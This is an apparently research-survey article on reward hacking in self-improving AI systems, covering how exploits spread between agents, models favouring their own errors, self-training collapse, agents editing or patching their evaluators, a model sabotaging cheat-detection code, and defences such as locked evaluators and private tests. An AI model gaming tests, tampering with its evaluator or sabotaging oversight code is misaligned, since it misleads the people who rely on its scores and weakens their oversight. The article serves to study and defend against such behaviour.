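How hard a task is for a model probably affects how often the model games it more than the model's ability alone does. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that didn't game standard tasks sometimes gamed harder versions of them. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained to write GPU kernels, reports the same pattern during training. An early version with 7 billion parameters often copied the PyTorch reference code instead of writing a kernel.

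The reason lies in how such training distributes reward. It compares each attempt with the others on the same task, roughly as follows:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task, and one of them games the test and gets a reward of 1. If the other 15 fail, the average reward is 0.06 and the gaming attempt has an advantage of about 3.9. If eight honest attempts also succeed, the gaming attempt and each honest success have an advantage of about 0.9. So training reinforces gaming most strongly when the model can't yet do the task.

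Switching to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters helped, but this model still gamed the task, more subtly. When it had to combine several operations into one fast kernel, it combined the trivial ones and left the one that needed the most computation to PyTorch. The designers then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functions.

### How exploits persist and spread

In most of the studies so far, an exploit affected only the run in which it appeared. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) examined whether one agent's exploit can pass to others in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. To produce agents that gamed their tests, they trained small open-weight models on documents about how a test environment works, then rewarded them for passing tests in an environment with known weaknesses. Models that had only one of the two kinds of training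 passed almost nothing on to other agents.

The study's definition of gaming is stricter than Weco's. A submission counts only if it contains one of three known exploits, passes the weak evaluator and fails a second evaluator that blocks those exploits, so a program that fails a harder test without using them doesn't count. The definition also leaves out other kinds of gaming, such as storing the expected answers, so the true rates could be higher.

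The researchers then gave other models some of these agents' passing code, written for different problems, to use as a reference. With ten examples from one source agent, the share of submissions that gamed the test was:

| Model that received the examples | Submissions that gamed the test |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% |
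| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |

The exploit's appearance strongly affected how often models copied it. This source agent's exploit looked like ordinary test setup code. A second source agent used a command with no obvious connection to the problem, and Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in only 18.6% of its submissions. Models that copied the first exploit may have taken it for part of the expected format, so the high rates don't show that they meant to cheat.

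GPT-5.5's rate of gaming the test was low at first, but when its first attempt failed and it received the error messages, it went on to game the test in about 15% to 25% of those cases, depending on the number of examples. Exploits also spread between agents through a shared memory of past solutions, and through written plans that contained no code from the source agent.

Hu and colleagues tested whether an exploit could outlast its source by setting up chains in which each agent learned from the previous agent's passing code. On the full set of problems, the exploit generally faded as honest solutions diluted it. On hard problems it often persisted, and in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents it became more common. Agents also added code comments justifying the exploit, and these became more persuasive along the chain.

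A simple model explains why difficulty matters. While exploits are still rare, each step in the chain multiplies their share of the passing code by:

R = k × θ / u

Here *k* is the number of examples each agent sees, θ is the chance that it copies the exploit when exactly one example contains it, and *u* is its chance of solving the problem when no example contains the exploit. If *k* is 5, θ is 0.1 and *u* is 80%, R is about 0.6 and the exploit dies out. If *u* is 30% instead, R is about 1.7 and the exploit spreads. It spreads because the agent produces fewer honest solutions for the next agent to copy, even though the agent is no more willing to cheat.

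The same process can occur in a self-improving system with an archive, because such a system also builds new versions from old ones that passed. The audit of the Darwin Gödel Machine described earlier found that problematic edits often persisted in the best agent's ancestry. By contrast, the agents in these chains never changed their own code, and the researchers created the first exploits on purpose. The rates therefore measure how easily an exploit spreads once it exists, not how often one arises.

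The study also found a limit to the spread. In one test, an agent wrote a final solution after seeing four candidates, including one from a source agent that had passed the tests. The exploit often survived into the final solution when no honest agent's candidate had passed, but almost never when at least one had.

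## What happens when the system is its own judge?

A system that judges its own work often improves at first. Later its score can keep rising while the work stays the same or gets worse, because a model tends to accept the kinds of mistake it makes. This can happen even when the judge works as its designers intended and no part of the system falsifies a record the way Eurisko's H59 did.

Most of the coding agents described so far had to pass tests that someone else wrote. In strict self-judgement, one model, or two copies of it, both does the work and judges it.

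### The generation-verification gap

Self-judgement can help only if a model judges better than it generates. This is often plausible. For example, checking a solution to an equation by substitution is easier than finding it.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this condition into a number. A generator *f* writes many answers to each question, a judge *g* scores them, and a filter keeps those with good scores. The generation-verification gap is:

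gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

Here J is the true average quality of the answers, such as the share that are right. In self-judgement, *f* and *g* are the same model. If the gap is positive, the answers that pass the filter are better than average, and training on them should improve the model. Calculating J requires the correct answers, so a system with no outside information can't measure its own gap.

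Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A judge that is right 80% of the time, on good and bad answers alike, accepts 64 of the 80 right answers and 4 of the 20 wrong ones. The share of right answers among those it keeps is:

64 / (64 + 4) ≈ 94%

The gap is 14 percentage points. Now suppose the judge makes the same errors as the generator, so it accepts all 100 answers. It is still right 80% of the time, because 80 of the 100 answers are correct, but it filters out nothing, so the gap is zero.

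A judge's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. If *p* is the share of answers that are right, *a* the chance that the judge accepts a right answer and *b* the chance that it accepts a wrong one, then:

share right after filtering = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

This is higher than *p* only if *a* is higher than *b*. A judge that rates the model's mistakes higher than its correct answers makes the results worse.

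Song and colleagues measured the gap on two sets of maths problems, with 128 answers per problem. For some small models, including Llama-2 7B, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every method of judging, even though the models solved some of the problems. Among larger models, those pre-trained with more computation closed more of the distance to a perfect score, at least when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Most models couldn't improve themselves on information-retrieval tasks or on reasoning tasks beyond their abilities.

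When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of filtering and training, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds, and the answers became less varied. The worked example suggests a reason. If the first judge gave the same verdicts on the 68 answers it had kept, it would keep them all again, including the four wrong ones. The models date from 2024, and current ones probably start with larger gaps. But the gap closed about as quickly in large models as in small ones, so a larger model may not be able to continue for many more rounds.

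### Do models favour their own mistakes?

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often models accept their own errors. They gave six fairly small open-weight models questions about medical images, then asked each model in a new conversation whether its answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

A lenient judge would accept many errors from any model, so the researchers also had each model judge wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a judge would accept a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times higher if the answer was its own. A judge that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

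These models may have favoured their own answers mainly because they would have given the same ones again. When they answered a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible answer in 79.0% of cases. Hiding the author's name or the answer itself can't prevent this kind of bias.

The errors also persisted through repeated correction. A model revised its answers over five rounds, using its own verdicts. At the end, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and the model judged them correct. It corrected at most 5.9% of them.

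For five of the models, the rate of accepting wrong answers was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on questions about medical images than on general ones. Asking about a single visible detail that would distinguish the answer from an alternative worked better than asking whether the answer was right. This check overturned 23.9% of the mistaken acceptances, but also 12.1% of the correct ones.

Evidence from written answers is less consistent. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) cites one study that found only limited evidence that chat models prefer their own answers. In another study, models favoured machine-written answers over human ones more than human raters did, but that could reflect a preference for machine-written text in general rather than for their own.

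### Essays marked by their own author

Pan and colleagues tested what happens when a model revises text to get a higher score from a copy of itself. They gave GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model, 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of the model scored each essay out of ten and suggested changes, and another rewrote the essay in response. After five rounds, three human raters scored each version using the same written criteria, without seeing the earlier versions.

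The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off or fell.

The conversation history seems to have mattered as much as the shared model. A third copy, which saw each essay on its own, gave marks close to the human ones. The judge's marks diverged from the human ones when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. When one saw more rounds than the other, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the criteria in the same way. They never used a different model as the judge, so their experiment can't show how much of the inflation came from using one model for both roles.

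GPT-4's marks were less inflated, and the human marks for its essays were rising by the end. This suggests that better models are less prone to the problem, although two models and 23 essays are weak evidence for a trend. Starting a fresh conversation for the judge is an easy precaution, but it isn't enough. Jin and colleagues did this every time, and their judges still accepted most of the wrong answers.

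### Training a model to agree with itself

A model can also judge its answers by how often it repeats them. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model this way, without supplying any correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and each solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise.

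At first, this worked about as well as training with correct answers, and the model's accuracy on unseen competition problems roughly doubled at its peak. But on the hardest of three training sets, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to write essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem.

Giving the same answer to every problem is the best possible strategy under this reward. If a model's most common answer appears in 24 of its 32 solutions, the average reward is 0.75. A model that always gives the same answer gets 1 every time, even if it ignores the problem.

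He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, showed mathematically how such training entrenches the answer a model already prefers. Suppose the model gives its most common answer with probability *p*. If one round of training fully optimised for agreement, the probability would become:

new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The number β controls how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose β is 1 and the model's most common answer, which it gives 40% of the time, is wrong. The model gives that answer 64% of the time after one round of training and 99% after five. Over the same five rounds, a correct answer that began at 30% falls to about 0.5%. Real training makes only part of this change in each round, so it takes longer.

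He and colleagues also tested five rewards that a model can calculate from its own outputs. Nearly every setting they tried eventually made the model worse, and the most stable lasted about 1,000 steps. The models inflated their scores in different ways. A reward for the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewards for low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. When the researchers trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only three cases.

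Other studies found that such training often fails. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that only models specialised in maths gained from majority voting. A general model training on science questions improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that on programming tasks, too, rewards based on a model's confidence helped early in training, but longer training risked reinforcing wrong solutions.

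Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers, 1% of the size of the training set, and stopping when its accuracy peaked. Training also stayed stable when they used the original model's majority answers throughout. Those answers were not based on any better information, but the model could no longer change the answers it was graded against as it trained. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes another safeguard, which intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. The reward still depends on the model's own answers, so the majority can still be wrong.

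### Why wrong verdicts sometimes do little harm

Training on majority votes helps even though the majority is often wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the errors mostly cancel. Each update to the model combines the lessons from many problems, so a wrong majority on one problem has little effect by itself. In their measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem.

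Correct verdicts can outweigh many unrelated errors because they tend to push the model in a common direction. If 256 problems each push the model one unit in the same direction, the total is 256 units. If the directions are unrelated, the typical total is only √256, or 16 units.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by reversing some of the correct labels. Reversing 20% at random left the direction of the update unchanged. They then reversed the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The cosine between the resulting update and the correct one fell to 0.29, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. With about 30% reversed by the rule, the cosine was −0.13, so the training pushed the model slightly away from correct solutions.

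Rahman and colleagues also found that some models still improve when many of the labels are wrong. They replaced correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains on maths and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama models got worse once half were wrong.

Even when a model's errors cancel out, training it on correct answers from an outside source works better than training it on its own answers. After 20 steps, the majority answer from Wilson and colleagues' main model was right on 77.2% of held-out problems, up from 74.7%. An identical model trained on correct labels reached 84.5%.

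These results are compatible with the later collapse because Wilson and colleagues studied short runs, in which the errors were still mostly specific to each problem. A model that gives the same answer to everything makes the same error everywhere, so the errors don't cancel out. Training for agreement probably turns harmless errors into shared ones, because shared errors get more reward.

A judge's errors also cancel out only when averaged over many verdicts, and a loop that keeps only its best-scoring version doesn't average. If an LLM judge scores 50 versions of an agent and the loop keeps the top one, the judge probably overrates the winner. A self-improving agent that selects whole versions of its code therefore has less protection against a bad judge than a model that trains on thousands of votes.

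### What gamed rewards teach a model

Training on a gamed reward can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic described a model that had learned about ways to cheat on coding tests and then trained on coding tasks where those cheats worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. For example, when researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour. Zhao and colleagues cite two newer studies. In one, cheating in 1% of the fine-tuning examples led to severe gaming in later training. In the other, reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Both support the idea that models learn to game from training, but they measured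 only gaming, so they don't replicate Anthropic's finding about other misbehaviour. The danger applies only to loops that retrain the model, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, which changed only the code around its model.

### Weco's retrospection trial

A model can also review its own work for gaming while an outside test supplies the score. Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI tried this method, which they called "retrospection", in their study of GPU kernels and algorithms. Gaming was common in the study without it. At certain points in a run, the agent's own model reviewed the search history, including the code changes and public scores, and judged whether the agent was exploiting the benchmark. If it judged that the agent might be, its critique went into the agent's later prompts.

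The researchers compared five settings. In one, no review took place. In three others, each step had a fixed chance of triggering a review, and in the last, a review followed every new best public score. They ran the study's three models on all its tasks, three times each, and again counted a public gain without a private one as gaming:

| When the model reviewed its work | Gaming on kernels | Gaming on algorithms |
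|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| 10% chance at each step | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| 15% chance at each step | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| 20% chance at each step | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

On kernels, two settings cut the rate by 17 to 19 percentage points and the other two did not help. On algorithms, none of the reviews helped much, and reviewing every new best score raised the rate by almost 21 points.

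The kernel results for random reviews are hard to explain. Over the 100 steps of a run, the three settings would produce about 10, 15 and 20 reviews. There is no obvious reason why 15 should help when 10 and 20 don't. Each setting had 387 kernel runs (43 tasks, three models and three runs of each), and if these were independent, the standard error of the 61.5% would be:

√(0.615 × 0.385 / 387) ≈ 0.025

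If the runs were independent, a 17-point drop would be far too large to be chance. But runs on the same task probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the true uncertainty is larger. The algorithm results are even less certain because they come from only ten problems.

A lower gaming rate also isn't necessarily an improvement. The rate could fall because more kernels made training faster, or only because fewer improved the public score. It would be zero for an agent that stopped attempting anything.

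The difference between kernels and algorithms may come from what the reviewer could see. A kernel that skips the gradient calculation has a visible gap in its code. An algorithm that overfits a few public test cases can look like sensible tuning, and the model reviewing its own work had no private scores to reveal the problem, only the information it had used to produce the algorithm.

Even when the reviewer correctly identified a kernel as gaming, the search could still favour it, because the critique changed neither the public score nor the rule for choosing which candidates to develop. Recognising gaming may often be easier than preventing it, since OpenAI's o3 could tell METR that its plan to game a test went against the user's intention. Zhao and colleagues didn't test a version that removed flagged candidates from the search.

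## Can the loop be built so that gaming does not pay?

Designers can remove the benefit of many kinds of gaming by taking the deciding score from tests that the system can neither see nor change. Weco AI's retrospection trial did not change the deciding score, so the search could still favour an exploit that the agent had recognised. AIDE², which the same company described in September 2026, accepts a change to an agent only when the agent does better on private tests. In one run, its agents improved on outside benchmarks and also gamed a separate set of tasks less often. This is the strongest counterexample to the failures described so far, though the evidence for the fall in gaming comes from only 38 comparisons.

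### How AIDE² uses two scores

AIDE²'s inner agent works towards public scores, while the outer loop keeps a rewrite of that agent only if it raises the average private score. If a rewrite led the inner agent to memorise public test cases, its public scores would rise but its average private score wouldn't, so the loop would discard the rewrite.

Srikanth and colleagues ran this loop for eight days on tasks that included training models, solving optimisation puzzles and improving other agents' harnesses. The loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two other runs accepted two and four rewrites.

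The private score affected which rewrites the loop kept. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so a loop that selected on public scores would have favoured them. Some were probably just lucky on the public tests, but a loop should reject those too.

In the main run, the human-built agent used a stronger language model to rewrite the agent being improved. To test a more literal kind of self-improvement, Srikanth and colleagues put one of the discovered agents in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-built agent was in charge. Three runs each are too few to say which is better.

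### Did the gains carry over?

The researchers tested four agents on benchmarks that had played no part in selection. ALE-Bench uses problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench uses machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench uses research code. The task from WeatherBench 2 was to improve a physics-based forecasting model. Higher scores are better, and the ranges are one standard error:

| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
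|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Version 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Version 85 (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6% ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Version 85 beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, which is good evidence that the loop did more than fit its own tests. Its advantage over the human-built agent is clear only on ALE-Bench, where the human-built agent was no better than the starting one. Version 85 and the human-built agent are level on FML-Bench and about one standard error apart on MLE-Bench. The gap between them on WeatherBench 2 is large, but it comes from three runs of a single task.

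The code changes also look like real improvements. The starting agent put its whole history into each prompt and always worked on its highest-scoring solution. Version 85 used short summaries, which made its prompts about 50 times smaller on two of the benchmarks, and divided its attempts among five strategies. Smaller prompts cost less, so the same budget paid for more attempts.

### How solid is the fall in gaming?

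Srikanth and colleagues measured gaming on GPU kernels, which weren't among the selection tasks. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into the training code of three small models. They counted a kernel as gaming if it was more than 1.02 times faster by itself and either lost over half of that speedup in training or crashed there.

The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for version 47 and 32% for version 85, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. With 38 combinations of kernel and model, these percentages correspond to about 21, 15, 12 and 15 cases. If the combinations were independent, the standard error of the difference between the first and last versions would be:

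√(0.55 × 0.45 / 38 + 0.32 × 0.68 / 38) ≈ 0.11

The fall of about 24 points is therefore roughly two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The evidence is weaker if some kernels appear in more than one combination. Version 85 and the human-built agent differ by only three cases, which could easily be chance.

The measure has the same weaknesses as the one in Weco's earlier kernel study. It can count legitimate kernels as gaming, and it would fall if an agent produced fewer kernels that passed the 1.02 threshold. Counting the kernels that made training faster would show whether the agent had become more useful as well as less prone to gaming.

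Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites caused the fall. One candidate is an instruction that version 85 adds to every coding prompt, telling the model that private data will decide its score and that it should prefer robust solutions. METR found that similar requests had no obvious benefit with o3, but instructions have reduced gaming in some newer models. An easy test would be to add only this instruction to the starting agent. If the rate of gaming fell just as far, most of the effect would come from a one-sentence instruction that an engineer could have written at the start.

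Another of version 85's safeguards had no effect. It penalised solutions whose scores were far from the median of the best candidates, to avoid choosing a lucky one. But the penalty never changed the order of the candidates, so the agent submitted the same solution it would have submitted without it.

All the researchers work at Weco, which also built the human-designed agent and the test for gaming. They published results that don't favour them, such as the inconclusive trial of the discovered agent in the outer loop. Still, a replication by another group would be stronger evidence than further runs by the company.

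### When the system repairs its own evaluator

One of version 85's changes affected its evaluator. The private scoring script for one task had a fault that made it crash on every test case if any one failed. Version 85 included a patch that stopped these crashes, and the agent described the patch as "a narrow, low-risk intervention targeting a verified failure ...". Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a repair and note that the system could have exploited the broken evaluation instead.

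They are probably right that the patch was a repair, since a solution that passes nine of ten cases should get credit for the nine. But the patch arose in an autonomous run and could raise the grade of the agent that contained it. It also shows that code in the agent could affect private scoring, so the agent and the scoring were less separate than the design suggests.

The patch also makes the main result harder to interpret, because a version with it may have been graded more leniently than earlier versions. Suppose the grade averaged 20 tasks and the patch raised the score on one from 0 to 0.6. The grade would rise by 0.03, or two-fifths of the total gain of 0.075, without any improvement in the agent's work. The real effect may have been much smaller. Regrading every version with the repaired script would show how much of the gain came from the patch. The outside benchmark results are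 better evidence because they don't depend on this script.

An agent's explanation of a change to its evaluator isn't enough to tell whether the change was a repair or tampering. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed its designers' markers also left a reasonable comment in the code. A better test is to run the changed evaluator on solutions of known quality, including bad ones. The change was a repair if the evaluator gives 0.9 to a solution that passes nine of ten cases and 0 to one that passes none, but it was tampering if the bad solution's score rises too.

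Even that test isn't enough if the system chooses which faults to repair. Suppose an evaluator has ten faults, five that lower scores and five that raise them. A loop that keeps changes that raise scores will tend to repair the faults that lower them and leave the others. Every edit would be correct, yet the final evaluator would be biased in the system's favour.

The EvilGenie benchmark includes a case that mixes the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro edited the testing script after a failed attempt to run the tests, apparently to fix a suspected error in how the script handled input and output. Its edits also removed the time limit. The solution was correct under the original script, so the agent gained nothing from the edits. Gabor and colleagues counted the edit as gaming but acknowledge that in ordinary software development, correcting a bad test may be what an agent should do.

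A sensible rule is to let the system report faults in its evaluator but not fix them. Someone else can then fix them and regrade the earlier versions. This would have taken little work for AIDE², since the fault affected one script.

### Locked code and hidden checks

The oldest defence is to put the evaluator where the system can't edit it, as Lenat did with Eurisko's protected layer. Google Cloud's guide *Reward hacking prevention* describes a current version for users of AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model evolves programs to improve an automatic score. Users mark the block of code that AlphaEvolve may change, and the guide tells them to check afterwards that everything else is unchanged. It also recommends rejecting programs that use certain functions, such as those that inspect other running code or access the operating system.

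Locking the code prevents tampering but doesn't correct a bad score. Google Cloud warns, for example, that AlphaEvolve may ignore a constraint if breaking it pays. Suppose the objective is:

objective = score − w × penalty

If breaking the constraint adds 10 to the score and 1 to the penalty, a program that breaks it gains a net 5 points when the weight *w* is 5 and loses 10 when *w* is 20. The guide advises increasing the weight substantially. If the constraint is absolute, rejecting the program outright would be safer, because then no gain in score can offset breaking it. Similarly, when the objective adds several scores together, AlphaEvolve may raise one and neglect the rest.

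The guide's other checks are easy to run and would catch some of the exploits described earlier. One is to suspect a program that finishes in microseconds, since it has probably stored the answer. Another is to run a program twice on the same input and compare results. None of them would reliably catch the Self-Taught Optimizer's accuracy of over 1000%, which came from an ordinary operation on arrays. Held-out data wouldn't help either if the designers scored it with the same faulty formula.

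Google Cloud's guide also recommends fixed random seeds, which make a program's score repeatable. But the program then faces the same inputs every time, and a long search can adapt to them. Google Cloud partly makes up for this by telling users to test the winning programs on held-out data afterwards. Benchmarks for GPU kernels have instead moved towards varying the inputs.

Designers can also hide the evaluator, and the guide recommends keeping the scoring logic in a file that the model can't see. This makes an exploit harder to plan, but a search can still find one by trial and error. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent got a perfect score by disabling a check it couldn't see, because it could edit the code that wrote the check's records. Hiding the evaluator is therefore useful in addition to locking it, but a poor substitute for locking it.

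### Why held-out tests work better for some purposes than others

Gabor and colleagues conclude from EvilGenie that held-out tests add little to an LLM judge for detecting gaming, while SpecBench measures gaming almost entirely with held-out tests. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the benchmarks use different kinds of hidden tests. EvilGenie draws its hidden tests at random from the same pool as the visible ones, and its programs are short, so a shortcut that passes the visible tests may well pass the hidden ones. SpecBench uses much larger programs, and its hidden tests combine features in ways that the visible ones don't.

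The two benchmarks also have different aims. EvilGenie examines whether a failed hidden test reveals cheating. The three commercial coding agents produced 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were clear gaming, three were heuristics and four were honest attempts, so relying on a hidden test alone would have wrongly labelled the four honest attempts as cheating.

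A self-improvement loop has to avoid rewarding failed solutions, but it doesn't have to identify why they failed. On EvilGenie's unambiguous problems, the only clear case of gaming that passed all the hidden tests was Gemini's edit to the testing script, where the solution was correct. Hidden tests would therefore have rejected nearly all the clear exploits, though some of the heuristics would have passed.

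The larger weakness of held-out tests is that they wear out, because repeated selection favours versions that happen to suit them.

Luck alone can produce a noticeable gain. Suppose 100 versions are equally good and each grade has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest grade will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value:

2.5 × 0.01 = 0.025

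That would be a third of AIDE²'s total gain. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, so an error of 0.01 is plausible. They also point out that a version accepted by mistake becomes the base for every later version.

Running each apparent winner again before accepting it would remove most of the luck. This would take little extra compute in a loop like AIDE², where few rewrites get that far. The loop could still adapt to the particular tasks in the private tests, and preventing that requires new tasks. A final set of tests that the loop never uses for selection gives an unbiased estimate at the end, but only if the designers don't keep changing the system and rechecking it on those tests.

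### LLM judges, exact verifiers and human review

Two LLM judges made no errors on EvilGenie's unambiguous problems, and GPT-5 made only one, a false alarm. However, the test included only 12 true cases of gaming, and Gabor and colleagues expect judging to be harder with larger programs and more complex goals.

Even a fairly accurate judge produces many false alarms when gaming is rare. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's study of GPT-5, which found gaming in 2.3% of runs and reported a false-positive rate of 4.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.7%. In 1,000 runs with those rates, the judge would flag about 19 of the 23 gamed runs and 45 of the 977 honest ones:

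19 / (19 + 45) ≈ 30%

So about seven flags in ten would be wrong. That is acceptable if a person reviews the flagged runs, but a loop that automatically rejected them would discard many good changes.

Exact verifiers avoid errors of judgement. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so persuasive writing doesn't help an agent pass. *VeriEvolve* (2026) mentions self-modifying agents that develop new benchmark problems alongside their own code while Lean remains the fixed verifier. But Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one somebody wanted proved, so an agent that helps write its own problems could still make them too easy.

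Even a simple and correct verifier can be gamed if the specification is incomplete. Gabor and colleagues recount how GenProg, an early program that evolved code, was supposed to sort a list but returned an empty one. It passed because the verifier checked only that the output was in order, and an empty list counts as ordered. Numerical problems also carry a risk of rounding errors, which Google Cloud lists among the weaknesses that AlphaEvolve may exploit. If a verifier lets points be a millionth closer together than the rules allow, a search for the tightest arrangement will tend to place them that much closer.

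The last defence is for people to read the changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers found the missing markers this way, and it works on exploits that nobody anticipated. The workload is manageable for now, since a person could read AIDE²'s seven accepted rewrites in a day or two. But Srikanth and colleagues say the resulting agents are hard to interpret and they don't know which parts matter. A reviewer could easily have approved the penalty on lucky scores, which looked like a safeguard but had no effect.

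### Scoring an agent by its descendants

Another approach is to change what the loop scores. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that an agent's own benchmark score is a poor guide to whether it will produce better agents. Their system chooses parents by the combined results of an agent and all its descendants, a group they call a clade:

clade score = tasks passed by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

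Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants pass 18 of 60, while agent B passes 8 of 20 and its descendants pass 33 of 60. A's own score is higher, but its clade score is 38% and B's is 51%, so the system would usually build on B.

The clade score predicted long-term improvement better than the measures used by two earlier systems, one of them the Darwin Gödel Machine. It correlated with later success at 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot, compared with 0.27 to 0.44 for the earlier measures. The best agent found using the clade score solved 56.7% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the better of the two earlier systems solved 53.3%.

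This protects the loop against luck, because an agent with one inflated score can't keep its place if its descendants do badly. It doesn't protect against an exploit that descendants inherit, and may make that problem worse. If an agent removes the markers from its logs, its descendants' logs will probably lack them too, and the descendants' false scores will all count in the agent's favour. The system still measures success by a coding benchmark, so its results can only be as reliable as that benchmark.

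### Letting the system edit how it improves

By contrast, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes more of the loop editable. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure decided what an agent should change next. A hyperagent combines the part that does the task with the part that proposes changes, and it can rewrite both.

In the first results, an agent that predicted whether a conference accepted a paper went from 0% to 71% on held-out papers, partly because it learned the required answer format, which the starting agent always got wrong. Transfer to a new field was a better test. Agents that had practised on paper review and robotics produced mathematical-proof graders that scored 63%, while the original agent made no progress in the same number of attempts. Nearly all of the benefit came from the part of the agent that proposes changes.

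Without being told to, the hyperagents also built tools to track their own performance and record what had worked. In one case, the system detected that its paper reviewer was accepting 99% of papers and corrected it, which raised accuracy from 49% to 63%. But the system can also edit the records these tools keep, and later versions rely on them. A mistaken or false entry could misdirect the search for a long time without changing any official score.

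In the main experiments, the hyperagents could change neither the evaluation nor the rule for choosing parents. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues let them edit the selection rule, starting from random choice. The average score on held-out tasks was 0.428 with random choice throughout, 0.491 when the system could edit the rule, and 0.532 with a fixed rule designed by people. The differences weren't statistically significant. Still, there is no sign yet that locking the selection rule makes these systems perform worse, so designers have little reason to risk letting the systems edit it.

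The researchers withheld the final test tasks from the agents, but they acknowledge that this doesn't stop an agent from gaming the training score. They also worry that such systems may eventually change faster than people can audit them. The audit described earlier reported at least one problem in nearly three-quarters of this system's rounds.

### Improving the evaluator along with the agent

If agents learn to exploit a fixed evaluator, designers could replace it as the agents improve, but the system might then choose an easier judge. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing the search into periods, in each of which one fixed LLM judge scores all the agents. At the end of a period, a new judge can replace the old one only by scoring higher on a separate set of examples with known answers, such as papers that people had accepted or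 rejected.

When the judge changes, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one. Otherwise an agent could keep a high rank because of a mistake the new judge wouldn't make. After AIDE²'s scoring script was repaired, the scores that depended on the old version also needed to be deleted.

In one experiment, the researchers kept a single reviewer without replacing it and let an agent improve its papers against that reviewer. The reviewer was right about 78% of the time on papers with known decisions. By the end, it accepted all 75 of the agent's test papers. No person read them, so they may have been very good, but other results make that unlikely. In the main experiment, four AI reviewers judged 100 papers by the best writing agent, and their acceptance rates ranged from 5% to 86%.

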